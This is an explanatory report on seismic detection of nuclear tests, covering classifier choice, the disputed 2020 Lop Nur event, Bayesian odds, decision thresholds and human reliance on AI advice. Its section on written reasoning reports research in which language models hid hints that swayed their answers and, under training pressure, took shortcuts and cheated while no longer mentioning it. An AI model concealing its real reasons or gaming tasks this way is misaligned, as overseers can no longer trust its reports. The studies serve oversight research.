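In the 2026 study of simulated gamma-ray spectra, tree-based models did best, using ratios that physicists had chosen. This one result supports the view that deep networks have no automatic advantage when the inputs are meaningful measurements. It is weaker support for interpretable models, because the best model was XGBoost, which uses a long series of trees that nobody can follow by eye.

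For seismic records, using a method whose steps can be checked does seem to reduce accuracy. Networks did a few points better than hand-picked measurements in the Pacific Northwest, and Kong's network clearly beat the P/S ratio in familiar regions. But the ratio's accuracy fell less in new regions, so an agency that used only the ratio would give up some accuracy in familiar regions and see a smaller drop when it moved to a new country.

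Choosing an interpretable model is difficult with few examples. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable classification methods on 79 data sets. They found no stable ranking, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Developers therefore have to compare several methods on their own data.

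### Signatures that nobody has named

An interpretable model can use only the measurements its developers gave it. If a new kind of test produced an unusual pattern in the trailing vibrations after the P wave, the five-stage system would miss it. The system could then misclassify the test as an earthquake even though every stage passed its checks.

Rudin replies that if an opaque model can find a hidden pattern, an interpretable model might find it too. This argument is reasonable when researchers have enough examples to discover and name the pattern. It doesn't help much with the first example of a new kind of event, though an opaque classifier trained on past explosions may well miss that event too.

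Developers can reduce the danger by having the model flag events that fit none of its explanations. A Bayesian network can calculate how probable the evidence is under each explanation it includes. If an event would be very unusual both for an earthquake and for a known explosion, the system should pass it to an analyst, even if "earthquake" fits slightly better. Hoffman and colleagues point out that their network provides such a measure of fit for each observation, but it covers only the measurements in the network. An agency could catch patterns outside those measurements by running an opaque model alongside the network and having analysts look at the events on which the two disagree.

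### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Language models seem to offer an easier way to get checkable steps, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model asked about the alarm above might write that the start times agree, that the source is shallow and that the P/S ratio is high. An analyst can check each statement against the records.

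The statements in a model's written reasoning may all be true without being the reason for its answer. *CASE* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if the question influences the answer only through that reasoning. An ordinary language model does not meet this definition, because it still has access to the question when it writes the answer. It could answer "explosion" because the question names a known test site, even if it first writes sound seismological reasoning.

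Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer by planting a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents a test of this kind. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained to reason at length may still be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such hints significantly more often than ordinary models.

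Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an analyst who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. These figures depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

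Planted hints test only for influences that the researchers thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work showing that models also reason unfaithfully when no hint is planted. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

A more direct test is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Google's small model Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for hard reasoning problems. The written steps therefore usually had little effect on the answers to easy questions and more on the answers to hard ones, where an error was also more likely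 to lead to a wrong answer. Assessing a possible nuclear test is presumably a hard question. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and one trained specifically for reasoning followed far fewer of the errors.

Penalising bad written reasoning during training can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. Words associated with cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

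The same could happen to a language model used to detect explosions. If developers rewarded it for explanations that seismologists approve of, it might learn to write about P and S waves regardless of how it reached its answer.

Developers can instead make the answer depend on the written steps. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. For the seismic alarm, the model could write the code that calculates the distances, start times and odds. An analyst could read the code, run it again and test it on a thousand earthquakes. The model might still write the wrong program or leave out important evidence. The method also does not work for open-ended judgements that nobody can write as a program.

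## How should people decide on a single uncertain alarm?

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint tremor from the direction of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In February 2026, US officials said a secret nuclear test had caused it, which China denied. Nobody outside the two governments can settle the matter by counting a detector's past successes, because there have been hardly any similar events.

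### What the instruments recorded

The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, it reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" (CTBTO, 2026).

The two signals could have come from an explosion in an underground chamber and the chamber's later collapse, which is how Rombach (2026) interprets them in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*. But two small earthquakes can also follow each other closely, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) points out. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart, which does not fit a collapse, because the chamber would collapse at the site of the explosion. The coordinates may be wrong by tens of kilometres, though, in which case the distance is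 not evidence for or against a collapse.

The US government puts the event's magnitude at 2.75. According to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026), the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR estimated that an explosion of this size would equal 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The treaty network can reliably identify nuclear tests only at about 500 tonnes or more.

If a chamber muffled the explosion, the yield was larger than the signal suggests. Rombach multiplies an American estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to account for a chamber and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. Rombach argues that an explosion this large was probably nuclear, because the chemical explosions that the treaty permits in weapons research are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is only that large if somebody muffled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to show. Without a chamber, a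 few tons of ordinary explosive could have produced the signal, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science.

The public analysis relies mainly on data from one station, Makanchi, about 720 km from the test site. Rombach says that national stations also recorded the event, but gives no details. With a single station, seismologists must estimate the direction of the source from the way the waves arrive, and at 720 km an error of five degrees moves the source by 63 km. Rombach places the event beneath the test site, while Osugi says the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 km away.

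The best evidence for an explosion is that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as is usual for explosions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR confirmed this pattern but warned that earthquakes can look the same, particularly at a single station. An earthquake sends out S waves unevenly, and one station may be in a direction that receives few of them. Even a perfect P/S measurement could not show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

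### Who concluded what

On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said of an alleged Chinese nuclear test that there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Six days later, he called it a "probable explosion" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The first phrase suggests a probability well above 90%, while the second could mean 70%. Neither report includes a number, so nobody can tell whether the assessment changed or only the wording.

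China denied the test without commenting on the two seismic events, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note.

The CTBTO says its data are not enough to assess the cause with confidence. NORSAR says it can neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told Brumfiel the event could still have been natural.

Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call the result inconclusive because a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no trace visible from above.

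In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation*, Kitov (2026) searched the treaty network's recordings for events too weak for the normal procedure. The method slides the record of a known event along new recordings to find stretches with the same shape. Kitov used 76 known events as templates and covered three days and a region roughly 750 km across. The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell in the hours when mines and quarries work, and Kitov thinks industry caused the majority.

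Analysts have not reviewed those 30 events, and Kitov does not link any of them to the signal at 09:18. The templates came from a catalogue of events since 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none was a known Chinese nuclear explosion. A search like this is good at finding repeats of familiar earthquakes and mine blasts, but it could easily miss a muffled test in a new tunnel.

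No published study appears to have run a trained explosion classifier on the event. Dengler (2026) guesses in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* that AI is one reason the case came up again after nearly six years, but names no model. Kitov's search compares recordings with stored examples and does not classify their causes. The US government has not said that it used a trained model.

A classifier's score would not have settled the argument, because the models described earlier learned mostly from larger or much closer explosions. Their scores would raise the same questions about missing examples as the P/S ratio does.

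### How far evidence should move a probability

The rule for updating a probability is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the new evidence, or prior odds, come from everything else known about the event. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there was an explosion, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was not. The staged alarm system in the previous section used this rule when it multiplied the odds by 60 for a high P/S ratio.

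As an invented illustration, take a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and evidence that is 100 times likelier under an explosion. The odds become

(1 / 9,999) × 100 ≈ 0.01,

or a probability of about 1%. Strong evidence has raised the probability a hundredfold and an explosion is still very unlikely. The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
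|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 77% | 97% |

Two people who agree completely about the seismogram can therefore end up at 1% and 97%.

The US government and NORSAR both found strong P waves, but both relied on the record from Makanchi. Their agreement mostly shows that neither misread that record, so it should not count as two pieces of evidence.

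Some of the evidence in this case barely changes the probability that a test took place. Suppose that 80% of hidden tests would leave no visible change in the satellite pictures, and that 95% of periods without a test would also show no change. Seeing no change then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, which lowers a probability of 50% to about 46%. China's denial has a ratio close to 1, since the government would presumably deny a test either way. The lack of convincing Chinese counterarguments, which Rombach thinks strengthens the American case, is also weak evidence because China routinely keeps most of its seismic data from outsiders.

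### Why both numbers are in dispute

One way to set the prior is to count events. Kitov's 30 events in three days would make about 3,650 a year. If China conducted one secret test a year, the prior for any one event would be 1 in 3,650. If it conducted one a decade, the prior would be 1 in 36,500. These figures are very rough because three days is a tiny sample and most of the events were in known mining or earthquake areas far from the test site. Counting only events near the site would raise the prior, but this event's location is uncertain.

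In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) starts from a much higher figure. Ford, a former State Department arms control official, finds the accusation highly credible because US officials also spoke of Chinese preparations for tests of hundreds of tons. They could hardly have learned that from a seismogram, so Ford infers that they have secret intelligence. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether they do, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust evidence they can't see.

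The strength of the evidence also depends on how the event was found. If an agency searched years of recordings for the tremor that looked most like an explosion, it was bound to find a suspicious one, because about 36 of 3,650 harmless events a year would show a pattern that only 1% of harmless events have. But if an intelligence source had pointed to 22 June before analysts checked that day's records, the same pattern would be far stronger evidence of an explosion. The United States has not said which happened.

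The likelihood ratio is no easier to estimate. The Star Tribune reports that Yeaw based the American conclusion on "comparisons between historic explosions and earthquakes", which describes a likelihood ratio in words. For the numerator, seismologists need to know how often a small explosion at Lop Nur would produce such strong P waves at Makanchi. Dengler gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest of these shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event, and a muffled explosion may differ from them in other ways too. The American tunnel explosion that Singh reported in September 2026 may help, but it was chemical and in different rock.

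For the bottom half, they need small earthquakes and industrial blasts from the same area. Many have occurred, but Kitov estimates that the official catalogue is complete only above about magnitude 4, so someone would first have to find the smaller events in the recordings and work out what caused each.

The comparison is much easier with a larger event. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site, a size at which there were real nuclear tests to compare it with. The event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of the old tests.

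### When the probability is high enough to act

A probability becomes a decision only once somebody has weighed the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a nuclear test, C_false the cost of acting when there was none, and C_miss the cost of doing nothing when there was one. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

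p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.1% if a miss is 999 times worse, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times worse.

Each possible response to an alarm has its own probability threshold. Reviewing a record takes an analyst an hour, so even a probability of 0.1% may justify it. A public accusation can damage relations for years and help to justify new nuclear tests, so it needs a much higher probability. These different thresholds partly reconcile the views of the two officials at the 2021 workshop. Sheffield's low tolerance for false positives suits decisions about diplomatic or military action, and Hague's preference for a high detection rate suits decisions about which signals to review.

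When a miss would be very harmful, the formula relies on the model's very low probabilities, which are the hardest for developers to check. Developers have many low-scoring signals, so they can easily confirm that signals with a score of 0.1% are rarely explosions, but the decision depends on how rarely. If a developer collects 1,000 such signals and finds no explosion among them, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 0.3%, by the rule of three. With a threshold of 0.1%, an agency should ignore all those signals if the true rate is near zero and act on all of them if it is near 0.3%.

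More earthquakes would not narrow the range much. To estimate a rate of 0.1% even roughly, the developer might want ten explosions among the signals with that score, which means about 10,000 such signals. The imaginary network from the first section recorded only ten explosions across all scores. An agency could act at a lower probability than the formula gives, as a safety margin, but it would then have to deal with more false alarms.

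### Leaving the question open

Developers can let a model abstain on a doubtful case, which means passing the case to a person or waiting for more data.

Suppose that a review always finds the truth and adds a loss of 1 unit, while a false alarm causes a loss of 100 and a miss 10,000. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Without the option of a review, the threshold for acting would be 100/10,100, or about 1%. With it, dismissing the alarm gives the lowest expected loss only if p × 10,000 is less than 1, so p is below 0.01%. Acting at once does so only if (1 − p) × 100 is less than 1, so p is above 99%. Everything in between should go to review, including the alarms in the first section's example, which had a 0.09% chance of being real.

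No available review could determine what the 2020 event was. The treaty lets governments formally question each other and provides for inspections on the ground, but neither can begin until the treaty enters into force. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's own seismometers must have recorded the event and suggested encouraging China to point outsiders to the data. Records from closer stations in several directions would improve the estimates of the location and the P/S ratio, but they might still not show whether an explosion was nuclear.

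Conformal prediction is a method of deciding when to abstain that comes with a guarantee. It does not require the model's scores to be calibrated. With six past explosions, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Keep the six explosions out of training and run the finished model on them.
2. Set the threshold at the lowest of the six scores.
3. Flag every new signal that scores at least as high.

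If a seventh explosion comes from the same source as the other six, each of the seven is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new one therefore has at most a 1 in 7 chance of scoring below the threshold, so the probability that the method flags it, called the coverage, is at least 6/7, or about 86%.

With six explosions, 86% is also the highest coverage that the method can guarantee without flagging everything. To guarantee more, the developer would have to set the threshold below every score seen so far, and can't tell from six examples how far below is enough. With n explosions, the highest possible guarantee is n/(n + 1), so guaranteeing 95% takes 19 explosions and guaranteeing 99% takes 99.

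The 86% is an average over all the sets of six explosions that an agency might have recorded. An agency whose six were all easy to recognise would set its threshold too high. There is a 5% chance that the true detection rate at the chosen threshold is below 61%, the same limit that six successes out of six gave in the section on testing.

Developers can do the same for earthquakes, of which they have thousands, and rule out "earthquake" for any signal that scores higher than 99.9% of them. Each new signal then gets one of four answers: explosion, earthquake, both possible or neither. "Both possible" is a reason to abstain, and "neither" means the signal is unlike anything in the records. The guarantee for explosions holds however rare they are, which is an advantage over precision. But it applies only to the share of explosions that the system flags, so an analyst still needs the base rate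 to know how likely an alarm is to be real.

The guarantee also fails if the new event differs in kind from the old ones. A guarantee based on six North Korean tests at one site would not cover a small, muffled test in China, and no calculation on the six records could reveal the problem.

### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

As described in the first section, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argued that if a model explains its reasons, experts will use their own knowledge to correct for gaps in its training data. Researchers have tested similar claims in other fields by giving people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and checking what they do when the advice is wrong.

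In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. But the combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the system, perhaps because they could then tell when to ignore it.

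*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) is the closest test of the laboratory's claim, because it used professionals and deliberately faulty models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice they received came from models the team had biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of what had influenced the model.

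| Help given to the clinicians | Diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with heat maps | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heat maps | 9.1 points lower |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a gain that could be due to chance. The clinicians did better without any advice, so they had the knowledge to do better. Because the biased models resemble a network that has learned a shortcut from scarce data, this result casts serious doubt on the idea that experts will make up for a model's weaknesses.

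Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI helper that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who saw the helper's route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its answer, because following a route is much less work than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the route made little difference. An analyst given a list of arrival times can check an alarm by redoing the subtraction, but a heat map offers no comparable check.

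A readable model is not always enough either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. People who could see the model's formula were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. This matters for models trained on few examples, because unusual cases are where they need correcting.

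The point at which people see a model's advice can matter more than how the advice is explained. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them make their own decision before seeing the model's answer. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the designs less.

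None of these experiments involved seismic analysts, who spend years reading such records and may be harder to mislead. But the clinicians were professionals too, and doctors see many patients with pneumonia and often learn whether a diagnosis was right. No analyst outside a government programme has had feedback on a muffled nuclear test, so the expert's experience has much the same gap as the model's training data. Seismologists can still contribute their knowledge of physics, for example that an event 59 km from a chamber cannot be that chamber collapsing.

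An agency could test its own analysts by showing them archived earthquakes, some with a model's correct verdict and some with a false verdict of "explosion". Half the analysts would write down their own judgement before seeing the verdict. Earthquakes are plentiful, so the agency could measure how often each group accepts a false alarm. It could measure much less accurately how often analysts would dismiss a real one.
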